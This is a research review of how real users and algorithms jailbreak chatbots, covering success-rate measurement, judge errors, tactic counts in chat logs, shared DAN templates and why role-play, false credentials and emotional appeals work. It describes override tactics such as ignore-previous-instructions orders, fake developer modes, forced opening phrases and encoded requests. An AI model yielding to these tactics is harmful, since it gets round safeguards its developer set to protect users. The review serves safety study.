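# How real users combine jailbreak tactics, and how their attacks compare with algorithmic ones

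## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to carry out a request its developer trained it to refuse. The models in this report are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the input can be a single message or a whole conversation. People write jailbreaks by hand and often combine several tactics in one message, such as giving the model a role to play, claiming to be a doctor and pleading for help. Researchers have also built programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Comparing the two kinds requires a definition of a jailbreak and a definition of success, and published studies differ on both.

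### Refusals and filters

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. This gives it many abilities, including some that its developer does not want it to use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two methods that developers then use to curb harmful output. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of ideal answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. A model trained this way will usually decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. However, the training does not reliably remove the knowledge, and NIST notes that attackers can try to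 recover the suppressed abilities.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add further checks around it. An input filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that blocks user messages that look harmful. An output filter checks the model's answer in the same way before the user sees it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that such filters also read the earlier conversation, since a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages. It also warns that disguised or indirect wording often gets past filters that look only at text, and suggests adding monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals.

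What a test measures depends on which of these layers the attack faces. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, and run it without filters, so an attack on it tests only the safety training. An attack through a company's own service must also get past any filters the company has added, so the success rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

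### Plain requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A plain harmful request asks for the forbidden thing without disguise or persuasion, and sometimes it works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports a challenge in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. The students made plain requests in 110 conversations, and 7 of those succeeded (6.4%). Across all 1,364 conversations, 185 succeeded (13.6%). The students did not assign tactics to tasks at random, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the tactics added, but it shows why a study of jailbreaks needs plain requests as a baseline.

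Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, a prompt injection puts instructions into material that the model reads, to make it act against its user or the company that deployed it. For example, a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails.

The terminology is not fully settled. NIST reserves "indirect prompt injection" for the web-page case. It uses "direct prompt injection" when the user types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer, which can look very much like a jailbreak. In a January 2024 blog post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison complained that an earlier edition of NIST's guide misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack (one by the system's primary user) intended to get around restrictions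 on output. The terms still overlap somewhat, because the same edition also describes an attacker injecting a jailbreak to override a system prompt, the standing instructions a designer gives a model.

### Tactics and composite attacks

A tactic is a single technique that can be separated from the rest of a jailbreak, and a composite attack combines two or more tactics. For example, one of the nine tasks in the Sapienza challenge was to make the model reveal a hidden word that its system prompt told it to protect. "What is the word?" is a plain request. A user could instead claim to be the engineer who set the word, which is a false credential, or ask for a story in which a character whispers the word to a friend, which is a fictional frame. A message that asks for the story, claims to be from the engineer and adds that a job depends on the answer is a composite of three tactics.

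(Strictly, the rule in this example comes from the operator's instructions and not from safety training. Researchers like such tasks because success is easy to check and nobody comes to harm.)

Timm and colleagues call a tactic a "primitive" and sort their 67 primitives by the job each does in the composite. The 23 core strategies carry the request itself, as the story does in the example. The 21 augmentations support the request without carrying it, as the claimed job does. The 17 transformations change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. The 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply. Even with at most one transformation per attack, there are more than 100 million valid combinations.

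Other researchers classify tactics differently. Giarrusso and colleagues use seven families with two levels below them, and mention earlier schemes of ten techniques in three families and ten patterns in five categories. The number of tactics counted in a prompt therefore depends partly on the scheme. For example, an annotator with a single label for emotional pressure would count a plea that mentions both a sick child and a deadline as one tactic, while an annotator who labels urgency separately would count two.

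### Where attacks come from

Ordinary users write many jailbreaks for their own purposes. These prompts, which no researcher commissioned, are called in-the-wild prompts. Some circulate in online communities as templates that other users can fill with their own requests. One well-known template, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), tells the model to act as an AI without its usual restrictions. Red-teamers attack a system with permission, so that its owner can measure and fix the faults. Some do it for pay, prizes or course credit. The HackAPrompt competition alone collected about 600,000 prompts.

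Algorithmic attacks come from an automated procedure. In some, such as PAIR, a second language model, called the attacker model, writes a jailbreak and uses the target's reply to revise it. Optimisation attacks such as GCG improve a prompt step by step using a numerical score, often by swapping fragments of text that make no sense to a human.

Many attacks don't fall clearly on either the human or the algorithmic side. The Sapienza students lacked the time and equipment to run an optimisation attack, but the rules let them paste in trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by machine. Giarrusso and colleagues put 51 conversations that relied mainly on such phrases in a separate category, "Automatic Attacks". In these conversations, a person chose the phrase, typed the request around it and judged the reply, but an algorithm had produced the phrase that was supposed to make the attack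 succeed.

For the FAR.AI test, Timm and colleagues collected jailbreak primitives that were largely human inventions, taking most of them from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They adapted these primitives and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then specified 500 more attacks using the same primitives.

They instead divide attacks into static and dynamic. An attack is dynamic if it is revised based on the target's responses or internals, and static otherwise, even if a language model rewrote the prompt beforehand. By that test, a person who rewords a request after every refusal is also conducting a slow search. "Human" and "algorithmic" are best treated as matters of degree, depending on how much of the wording a person wrote, who picked the combination of tactics, and who or what revised the attack.

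### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak's success is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which the attack succeeds. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the procedure out formally. A tester starts from a plain harmful request P. The attack turns it into an altered prompt τ(P), and the model L returns a response. The judge J then gives that response a 1 or a 0 according to whether it fulfils P. With n requests and one attempt at each, the rate is

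ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(P)); P).

When a study makes several attempts at each goal, it can average over all the attempts or count the goal as broken if any attempt worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because published rates reflect the fraction of goals broken, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. They add that papers often leave the exact calculation unclear.

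The figures in the table are invented. A tester makes four attempts at each of five harmful requests. A lenient judge counts any response other than a refusal as a success, while a strict judge counts only an answer with usable content.

| Goal | Refusals | Vague or off-target answers | Usable answers | Successes, lenient judge | Successes, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
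| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ASR by attempts** | | | | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| **ASR by goals** | | | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The same twenty responses give a success rate of 15%, 40% or 80%, depending on how strict the judge is and whether attempts or goals are counted. A lenient judge counting attempts and a strict judge counting goals both get 40%, so two papers could report the same rate and mean quite different things. More attempts per goal would raise the rates in the bottom row further.

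Some studies count attacks rather than attempts or goals. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of the 72 goals they wrote for each domain.

The list of goals needs checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large earlier comparison. In that comparison, the unaltered requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some requests, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps, asked for nothing that a provider forbids. Of ten requests in the political category, the researchers found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. Answering requests that break no rule raises a model's ASR even though it is not a failure.

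### How far to trust the judge

Real judges fall between the two in the table, and they also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people grade responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful, which includes partial answers with heavy caveats. Timm and colleagues told their human labellers to reject generic or hedged answers and accept only specific, actionable content that served the attacker's original goal. An answer that opened with an apology still counted if it went on to deliver that content.

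Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors distort the rate. If α is the true success rate, the expected result is

ASR = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

A judge's errors can make one model look clearly safer than another when both are equally vulnerable, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge correctly flags 76% of the real jailbreaks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the safe responses, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.46. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second model, the measured ASR is 0.60.

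The same can happen when comparing two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks with nonsensical suffixes may draw more confused, made-up answers from the target, and that common judges tend to mistake such answers for successes. If so, a careless comparison would favour optimisation attacks over prompts people wrote in ordinary language.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. On a sample balanced so that guessing would score 50%, one widely used judge was 45% accurate on one model's answers to direct harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. The labellers saw only responses that a different automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample left out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Accuracy over all responses would be higher,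 but the flagged responses are the ones that a reported ASR counts as successes.

Judges also do not agree well with one another. On the benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judges produced attack success rates (ASRs) about 30% apart for each of two target models. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defences, found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual responses and cautions against treating any single judge's ASR as the truth. Using several judges does not necessarily help, because in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they were sometimes wrong even when nearly unanimous.

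A strict, carefully checked judge does better, but it misses some successes. Timm and colleagues counted a response as a jailbreak only if it passed separate automated tests of compliance, relevance and harmful content. On 600 human-labelled responses, the combined judge counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. By the formula above, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%. Neither team checked whether the instructions were correct, so a fluent and detailed recipe that would never work could pass as a success in both studies.

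## What real users combine in their jailbreaks

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues studied which tactics people use to jailbreak chatbots when nobody has asked them to. They used an automated judge to select jailbreak prompts from logs of real conversations, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 identify the tactics in each one. They counted about six tactics per prompt, more than in several algorithmic attacks. That number depends heavily on how they chose the prompts and what they told GPT-4 to count.

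### Counting tactics in chat logs

The logs came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M (released in 2023) and WildChat (described in a 2024 paper). Jiang and colleagues kept conversations that had a single user message and in which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged that message or the reply. Many flagged messages are plain harmful requests. To remove these, the researchers sent every message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training that they expected to refuse undisguised harmful requests. They kept a message only if the classifier Llama-Guard rated Tulu2's answer harmful. This left 16,854 prompts.

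The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics, each with a definition and an example. GPT-4 used this list to label the whole set. It first reduced each prompt to a plain request, then listed every tactic that turned this request into the full prompt, quoting the words that showed the tactic and giving a reason for the label. If nothing on the list fitted, GPT-4 could define a new tactic.

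GPT-4 produced 105,438 labels, an average of 6.26 per prompt. It often described the same thing in different words, so Jiang and colleagues converted each definition into a numerical representation of its meaning and grouped definitions with similar representations into 5,688 clusters.

The 5,688 clusters probably count many common tactics more than once, because the method split them according to how GPT-4 happened to word them. The LMSYS prompts alone gave 2,526 clusters and the WildChat prompts 3,903, a total of 6,429. If the researchers grouped the definitions in the same way each time, only about 740 clusters appeared in both logs. Two large groups of chatbot users are unlikely to have had so little in common. The example clusters in the preprint of *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) also look loosely defined. A cluster about playing a rule-breaking AI, for instance, includes a definition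 about threatening the model's existence.

### Stories, characters and orders

The table gives the seven commonest tactics in the two logs.

| Tactic | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious scenario | Sets the request in an invented situation | 15.5% |
| Assigned personality | Gives the model a character inclined to comply | 8.8% |
| Enforced compliance | Orders the model to comply whatever the request | 8.2% |
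| Leading sentence | Supplies the opening words of the answer | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant distractors | Adds scenes or details with no bearing on the request | 7.0% |
| Pseudonyms and code | Replaces harmful words with indirect ones | 4.3% |
| Softened wording | Describes the request in milder terms | 4.2% |

Another eight tactics have shares between 1.7% and 4.1%. They include orders to break the rules, demands for a particular style, requests nested inside another task, fixed output formats, and orders to ignore previous instructions.

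Jiang and colleagues call these figures a "percentage of occurrence" without saying whether they are shares of the prompts or of the labels. If 15.5% is a share of labels, there is almost one fictional scenario per prompt (0.155 × 6.26 = 0.97), whereas if it is a share of prompts, fewer than one prompt in six contains such a scenario. The ranking is the same either way.

Claimed professions and emotional pleas are not among the fifteen most common tactics, and neither was on the list that GPT-4 received. GPT-4 still labelled one user's claim to be a comedy writer on a talk show "False Professional Pretext", and in another prompt it identified an assurance that everyone involved had consented. Such claims may be more common than the ranking suggests, because GPT-4 had no ready-made label for them and could have split them across many small clusters.

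In their preprint, Jiang and colleagues diagram which tactics occur together and note that rare tactics often accompany a few dominant ones, such as fictional justifications, detailed instructions and giving the model a sexual character. A typical composite attack in these logs therefore seems to combine a familiar tactic with a less common one.

Many of the example prompts in the preprint ask for sexual fiction or for abuse of some group. Someone who wants an erotic story has to describe an invented scene and characters, whether or not these help to get past the safety training. The tactic labels cannot distinguish these scenes from ones invented to disguise a request.

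Several tactics on the original list are also ordinary ways of asking for text, such as asking politely, requesting a certain style, or giving instructions about length or dialogue. If a user politely asks for a long story about a massacre, in vivid prose and with plenty of dialogue, GPT-4 could find four tactics in that message (the fictional scenario, the polite tone, the style constraint and the extra instruction), even if the user had never been refused and was not trying to avoid a refusal.

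### Do users combine more than algorithms?

Jiang and colleagues labelled prompts from other sources in the same way. Three of these sources were algorithmic attacks: PAIR, its close extension TAP, and PAP, which rewrites requests to imitate human persuasion. They also labelled 666 shared DAN-type templates, and jailbreak templates from two test suites for language models, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust.

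| Source of the prompts | Prompts | Clusters | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 8,981 | 3,903 | 6.93 |
| Shared DAN-type templates | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 2,526 | 5.49 |
| TAP | 398 | 149 | 4.68 |
| PAIR | 400 | 162 | 4.64 |
| PAP | 398 | 118 | 3.93 |
| TrustLLM templates | 1,400 | 280 | 3.24 |
| DecodingTrust templates | 5 | 5 | 1.60 |

From these figures, Jiang and colleagues conclude that users' prompts are "more adversarial" than those of PAIR, TAP and PAP. The labelling does detect real differences, since GPT-4 found only about two tactics per prompt in public safety-training data. But the gap between users and algorithms may be smaller than it looks, for several reasons.

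The researchers included only user prompts that had succeeded against Tulu2-7B. If prompts with more tactics succeed more often, this filter made the average number of tactics per prompt higher than it would be across everything users tried. But some undisguised prompts must also have passed the filter and lowered the average, since elsewhere in the paper a model of the same size with the same training data complied with 20.8% of plain harmful requests. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

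GPT-4's instructions probably favoured the users. Jiang and colleagues told the model to list every strategy it could find, and they drew up its starting list from user prompts. A tactic common among users was therefore likely to have a label already, while one peculiar to PAIR would have needed a new definition. The researchers describe no human check of GPT-4's labels.

The two logs also differ by 1.44 tactics per prompt, while LMSYS-Chat-1M exceeds TAP by only 0.81. The count varied more with the service people used than with whether a person or a program wrote the prompt. The templates show a similar pattern, as the DAN type has a higher count than the two logs combined and the TrustLLM set has a lower count than all three algorithmic attacks.

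The cluster counts are even harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues say that users' prompts contain the richest set of unique tactics, but they took 16,854 prompts from the logs and only about 400 from each algorithm, and a larger sample will yield more clusters whatever its source. PAIR produced slightly more clusters per prompt than the logs did (0.41 against 0.34), but new clusters become rarer as a sample grows, which puts the logs at a disadvantage, so a fair test would use samples of equal size.

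Some prompts in the logs are shared templates. One example on the researchers' list tells the model to respond as DAN, and another describes an AI called Alphabreak, a persona that also circulated on prompt-sharing sites. A user who pastes in such a template sends an attack that combines several tactics, but didn't combine them personally.

### Templates and the people who write them

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the templates directly in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying on the posters' tags and labels or, for the open datasets, on their own reading. Three labellers checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost completely. The 666 DAN-type templates in the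 table above come from this project.

Shen and colleagues report 131 jailbreak "communities", meaning groups of similar prompts. They compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to find densely connected groups in the resulting network. About nine in ten of the groups have fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared prompts from each over 42 days. For the 11 larger groups, the averages were 24 accounts and 208 days.

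The larger groups differ in how many tactics they combine. Shen and colleagues describe the oldest group, "Basic", as using a single strategy, which is to assign the DAN persona and constantly remind it that it need not follow the rules. Prompts in the "Advanced" group add an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake developer mode, false statements about the limits of the model's knowledge, and a demand that it make up an answer if it has none. They average 934 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), compared with 426 for the "Basic" group. "Virtualization" prompts first describe an invented world or machine and then place all the other tactics inside it.

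Even "Basic" seems to combine several tactics. Its most typical prompt also sets up a game in which DAN loses points for refusing, tells the model to stay in character, and claims it has abilities it lacks. GPT-4, instructed to list every tactic, would probably find half a dozen where Shen and colleagues identified one. That would help explain the 6.57 for shared templates.

The shared jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of the other prompts in the collection. They grew longer over 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. Writers may have added material when an update broke their old prompts, but three peaks in one year are weak evidence for this.

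Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, posting nine prompts each on average, and one Discord account refined and posted 36 over 250 days. New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. People sharing the "Anarchy" prompts on Discord asked others not to post them publicly, to avoid detection, and these prompts took more than 100 days to reach other platforms.

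Shen and colleagues also tested how well the templates worked. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large groups and used them to put 390 forbidden questions to six models, five times each. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average success rate over all attempts was 68.5%, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a template. The rate without a template is high because the questions include requests for legal opinions, financial advice and political campaign material, which the models often answered. A template could also make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, as when GPT-3.5 wrote a set of campaign emails when asked plainly but refused under a template that gave it an erotic persona.

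OpenAI was responding by then, and on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 templates succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective templates, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The popular templates may have had so many near copies because small changes like these could make a template effective again.

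### Jailbreaks and ordinary conversation

Shen and colleagues compared jailbreaks with other prompts people had chosen to share, many of which were elaborate role-plays. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats instead and found hardly any difference in complexity (*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025).

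The researchers pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat supplied almost 90% of them. The rest came from the open dataset OASST2, the discontinued chat-sharing site ShareGPT, and red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conferences of 2023 and 2024. Software scored the messages for toxicity. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored above 0.5 (36,288 conversations), and as a failed one if only the user did (73,941).

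From this pool they drew a sample of 103,981 conversations and measured the text in a dozen ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how well it compresses, how hard it is to read and how predictable a small language model finds it. They compared the groups with a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

Here X is the measurement for a random message from one group, and Y is the same measurement for a random message from the other. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 or −1 means the groups do not overlap. Creo and colleagues treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

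Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The other three were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were longer (δ = 0.20), had a less varied vocabulary (δ = −0.18), and scored lower on the compression measure (δ = −0.16). Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.20 means that a message from a successful jailbreak is longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Length may well explain all three differences, because the other two scores tend to fall as a text gets longer.

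These results are compatible with the finding of six tactics per prompt. A short message in everyday words can assign a role, set a scene and dictate how the answer should begin. That message would use three tactics but score as simple on every measure Creo and colleagues used. To show a contradiction, we would need evidence that ordinary chats contain as many tactics as jailbreaks, and Jiang and colleagues give no count for ordinary chats. That count might not be small, because people also assign roles, invent scenes and specify formats when they want help with a cover letter or a bedtime story.

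The toxicity rule is a more serious problem for the complexity study. It counts a conversation as a jailbreak if a user insults a chatbot and gets an insult back, but counts a polite conversation as normal even if the user poses as a toxicologist and gets instructions for making a poison. Both kinds of error put conversations in the wrong group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are.

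Creo and colleagues go further and conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that human jailbreaking has a practical ceiling. They point out that none of their measures follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. But the exponential and lognormal distributions they tested as alternatives have no maximum either. The results show that very complex messages are rare, but they don't show that people can't write them.

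Their other argument is that the complexity of users' messages stayed level over time in WildChat, the only collection with dates over a long enough period. This seems to conflict with the fact that shared templates grew longer in 2023. Both could be true if a few template writers kept adding to their prompts while most people's messages became no more complex.

All of these logs are getting old, and the figures drawn from them don't show how people approach the models of 2026. The prompts Jiang and colleagues mined date from 2024 at the latest. Creo and colleagues had somewhat newer material, since their copy of WildChat held 990,372 conversations, compared with 570,000 in the version Jiang and colleagues cite, and the second DEF CON collection dates from August 2024. But the DEF CON participants were there to attack the models, so their conversations are weaker evidence about everyday use.

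### Who tries it, and why

Logs usually contain little information about the people who sent the messages. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed users directly for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 906 of these weekly users completed the main survey and passed its quality checks.

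The survey asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, then whether the person had tried to make it produce something it had intentionally refused, so respondents did not need to know the word "jailbreak". Of the respondents, 114 had tried to get past a refusal once and 117 several times. The paper gives the proportion as a fourth, 27% and 28% in different places. These figures seem to use different denominators, because 231 people are 25.5% of the full sample but 27.7% of the 834 who answered the question about refusals. If the sample was typical of weekly users, roughly 9% of UK adults had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024.

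Most respondents had never met a refusal. Among the 351 who had, about two in three tried to get past it.

Men were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, 60 of 380 women). People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried it, as were very new and very long-standing users. Age made no significant difference. However, Grosse and Ebert could not predict who would jailbreak when they combined these characteristics in one statistical model.

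Respondents could give more than one motive, and three were about equally common: exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and getting specific information (120). One person wanted a gory scene for a book they were writing. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a legitimate request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking".

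The survey's definition is broad, including anyone who reworded a harmless question after a mistaken refusal, and it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. The answers also depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Still, the survey fits reasonably well with the logs, in which about 5% of conversations met Creo and colleagues' definition of an attempted or successful jailbreak. Many people try jailbreaking, and half of those in the survey had done so only once.

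The survey did not cover what people typed, so it cannot connect motives to tactics. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied how 92 participants with different kinds of expertise created jailbreak prompts. The researchers then used this work to design a program that generates such prompts. PsyPost's *LLM red teamers* reports on interviews with people who attack chatbots for fun. Inie, one of the researchers, said the team "basically just asked the people who are good at this" for their techniques and reasons, and catalogued 35 techniques.

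## How role-play, false credentials and emotional appeals work on a model

A chatbot cannot check who is typing or what that person will do with the answer, so its only evidence is the text of the conversation. A user who adds a fictional character, a job title or a story about a sick relative changes much of that evidence, even if the request stays the same.

### What each tactic changes

Role-play changes who seems to be speaking. A chatbot normally replies as a polite assistant, the character its developer trained to refuse harmful requests. When a user asks for the words of a villain or an AI without rules, the model has to produce what that character would plausibly say, and such a character would rarely refuse. Developers cannot simply remove this ability, because people want it for games and fiction. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) note in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that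 some models are explicitly trained to play roles.

A false credential gives the model a false reason to see a request as legitimate, while the model still speaks as itself. A question about lethal doses of a painkiller is alarming when it comes from an anonymous stranger, but it is routine for a hospital pharmacist, who needs the actual numbers. A user who falsely claims to be a pharmacist is therefore asking for an answer that the model ought to give to a real one.

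A user who claims a profession, such as pharmacist, accepts the model's rules and claims to be someone they allow for, while one who claims system privileges is asserting authority over the rules themselves. Users do the latter by posing as the developer or announcing that a test mode has switched off the restrictions. Examples include the fake developer mode in the "Advanced" templates that Shen and colleagues collected, and the user described earlier who poses as the engineer who set the secret word.

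A company that controls a chatbot can give its instructions in the system prompt, which users normally cannot edit, so a developer can defend against false claims of privileges by training the model to disregard any such claim in a user's message. Disregarding every claimed profession would do more harm, because real pharmacists, like impostors, can state their job only in the message.

An emotional appeal makes refusing seem more harmful without making the requested information any less dangerous. Refusal usually looks like the cautious choice because it seems, at worst, to inconvenience someone. If the user writes that a child is ill or that a job depends on the answer, refusing seems to hurt somebody too. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) defines a negative appeal as one that uses bad consequences and emotions such as guilt, fear or anger to win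 someone over. A positive appeal uses feelings such as empathy or hope.

### The grandmother story

The "grandma exploit", a jailbreak that became famous in 2023, combines role-play, false credentials and an emotional appeal. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an emotional appeal, shared by a Reddit user, that got a model to provide a bomb recipe.

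The best-known versions of the grandmother jailbreak combine role-play with an emotional appeal. The user expresses grief for a dead grandmother and asks the model to speak as her. Her former job explains how she knows about the forbidden process, and the model is supposed to describe it as she once did at bedtime, so the instructions take the form of a comforting story.

The job is an unusual credential because it belongs to the character. It explains why the character would know the answer, whereas a user's claimed profession explains why the user should receive it. The bedtime story also helps the attack, because a refusal would be out of place in that kind of text.

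One successful conversation cannot show which part mattered. A proper test would put the same request to the model with every combination of the four parts, from none to all, which makes 16 versions (2⁴). It would also need to repeat this with many other requests, because the story might happen to suit this particular request.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, one of which they call "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harmful output. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a prompt that the chatbot can't refuse without doing badly at predicting text or following instructions.

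To demonstrate this, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. Instruction training favours obeying this harmless demand, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text. GPT-4 went on to give harmful information about harassment and crime, but no longer did so when the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting. The "leading sentence", the fourth most common tactic in the chat logs that Jiang and colleagues studied, works the same way.

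In another test, Wei and colleagues used prompts to ban apologies and other wording that refusals normally contain. This also produced forbidden answers. When they reversed the rules and told GPT-4 to consider apologising, it gave no forbidden answers to the test set's requests.

The other failure mode is "mismatched generalisation", in which safety training covers only some of the many skills a model learned in its enormous first round of training. For example, GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues think its safety training probably included no text this unnatural.

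Wei and colleagues classify the DAN persona as a case of competing objectives, because the prompt gives dense instructions for playing the character and tells the model to start its answers with the character's name. Role-play can also involve mismatched generalisation if the invented world or the answer format is unlike anything in the safety training. Wei and colleagues include unusual output formats and strings of distracting instructions among their examples of this failure.

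Competing objectives best explain why false credentials work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the idea with a similar case, in which a harmful request is disguised as an educational enquiry and the aim of being helpful overrides the aim of being harmless. An emotional appeal sets the same aims against each other by making help seem more urgent. Either tactic could also exploit a gap in safety training if the training examples were mostly blunt requests with no story about the user.

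The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A developer can close a gap in coverage by adding the missing kind of example to the safety training, but more examples won't remove a real conflict of aims, since a model that learns to refuse everyone who claims to be a nurse will also refuse real nurses. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove the conflict either, because it comes from what the training rewards.

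Their tests are good evidence that particular instructions change the model's answer. But they observed only inputs and outputs, so the explanation in terms of objectives remained a hypothesis. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* still described the causes as insufficiently understood.

### Forty ways to persuade GPT-3.5

Zeng and colleagues studied what persuasion could do without elaborate characters or scenes. They compiled 40 techniques from research in psychology, marketing and other fields, and classed 31 as ethical and 9 as unethical. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using whichever technique they named. These rewritten requests are the PAP prompts that Jiang and colleagues later compared with prompts users wrote themselves.

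The first experiment used 42 harmful requests, three from each of 14 categories in OpenAI's usage policies. The program wrote 20 versions of each request with each technique, and the researchers sent the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success.

GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeals and "authority endorsement" were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time in some categories. Threats generally did worse. Negative emotional appeals worked better for political campaigning than for unauthorised legal advice, while logical appeals did much better on legal advice.

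"Authority endorsement" means citing a trustworthy source, such as a major news outlet, to support a claim. This scheme classes false credentials under a separate technique, "misrepresentation", and the published example is a user who claims to be a forensic scientist. The success of authority endorsement is therefore not direct evidence that false credentials work.

Zeng and colleagues checked the prompts and found that 92.9% applied the intended technique correctly. But the rewriting often also changed the request. One published prompt opens with regret over the damage done by home-made explosives and then requests a general account of the chemistry, which sounds milder than asking how to build a device. Some of the effect that Zeng and colleagues credit to persuasion may come from this softer wording, which is itself a common tactic.

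In a second experiment, the researchers tried to get five models to comply with 50 harmful requests. For each request, they tried all 40 techniques in turn, starting a new conversation each time, and stopped when one worked or after ten rounds. At least 92% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

That rate is the share of requests broken, with up to 400 attempts allowed per request. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 0.6% would be enough to break 92% of the requests. The first experiment suggests that the real chance was probably much higher for some techniques, but the 92% does not show that a typical persuasive message worked.

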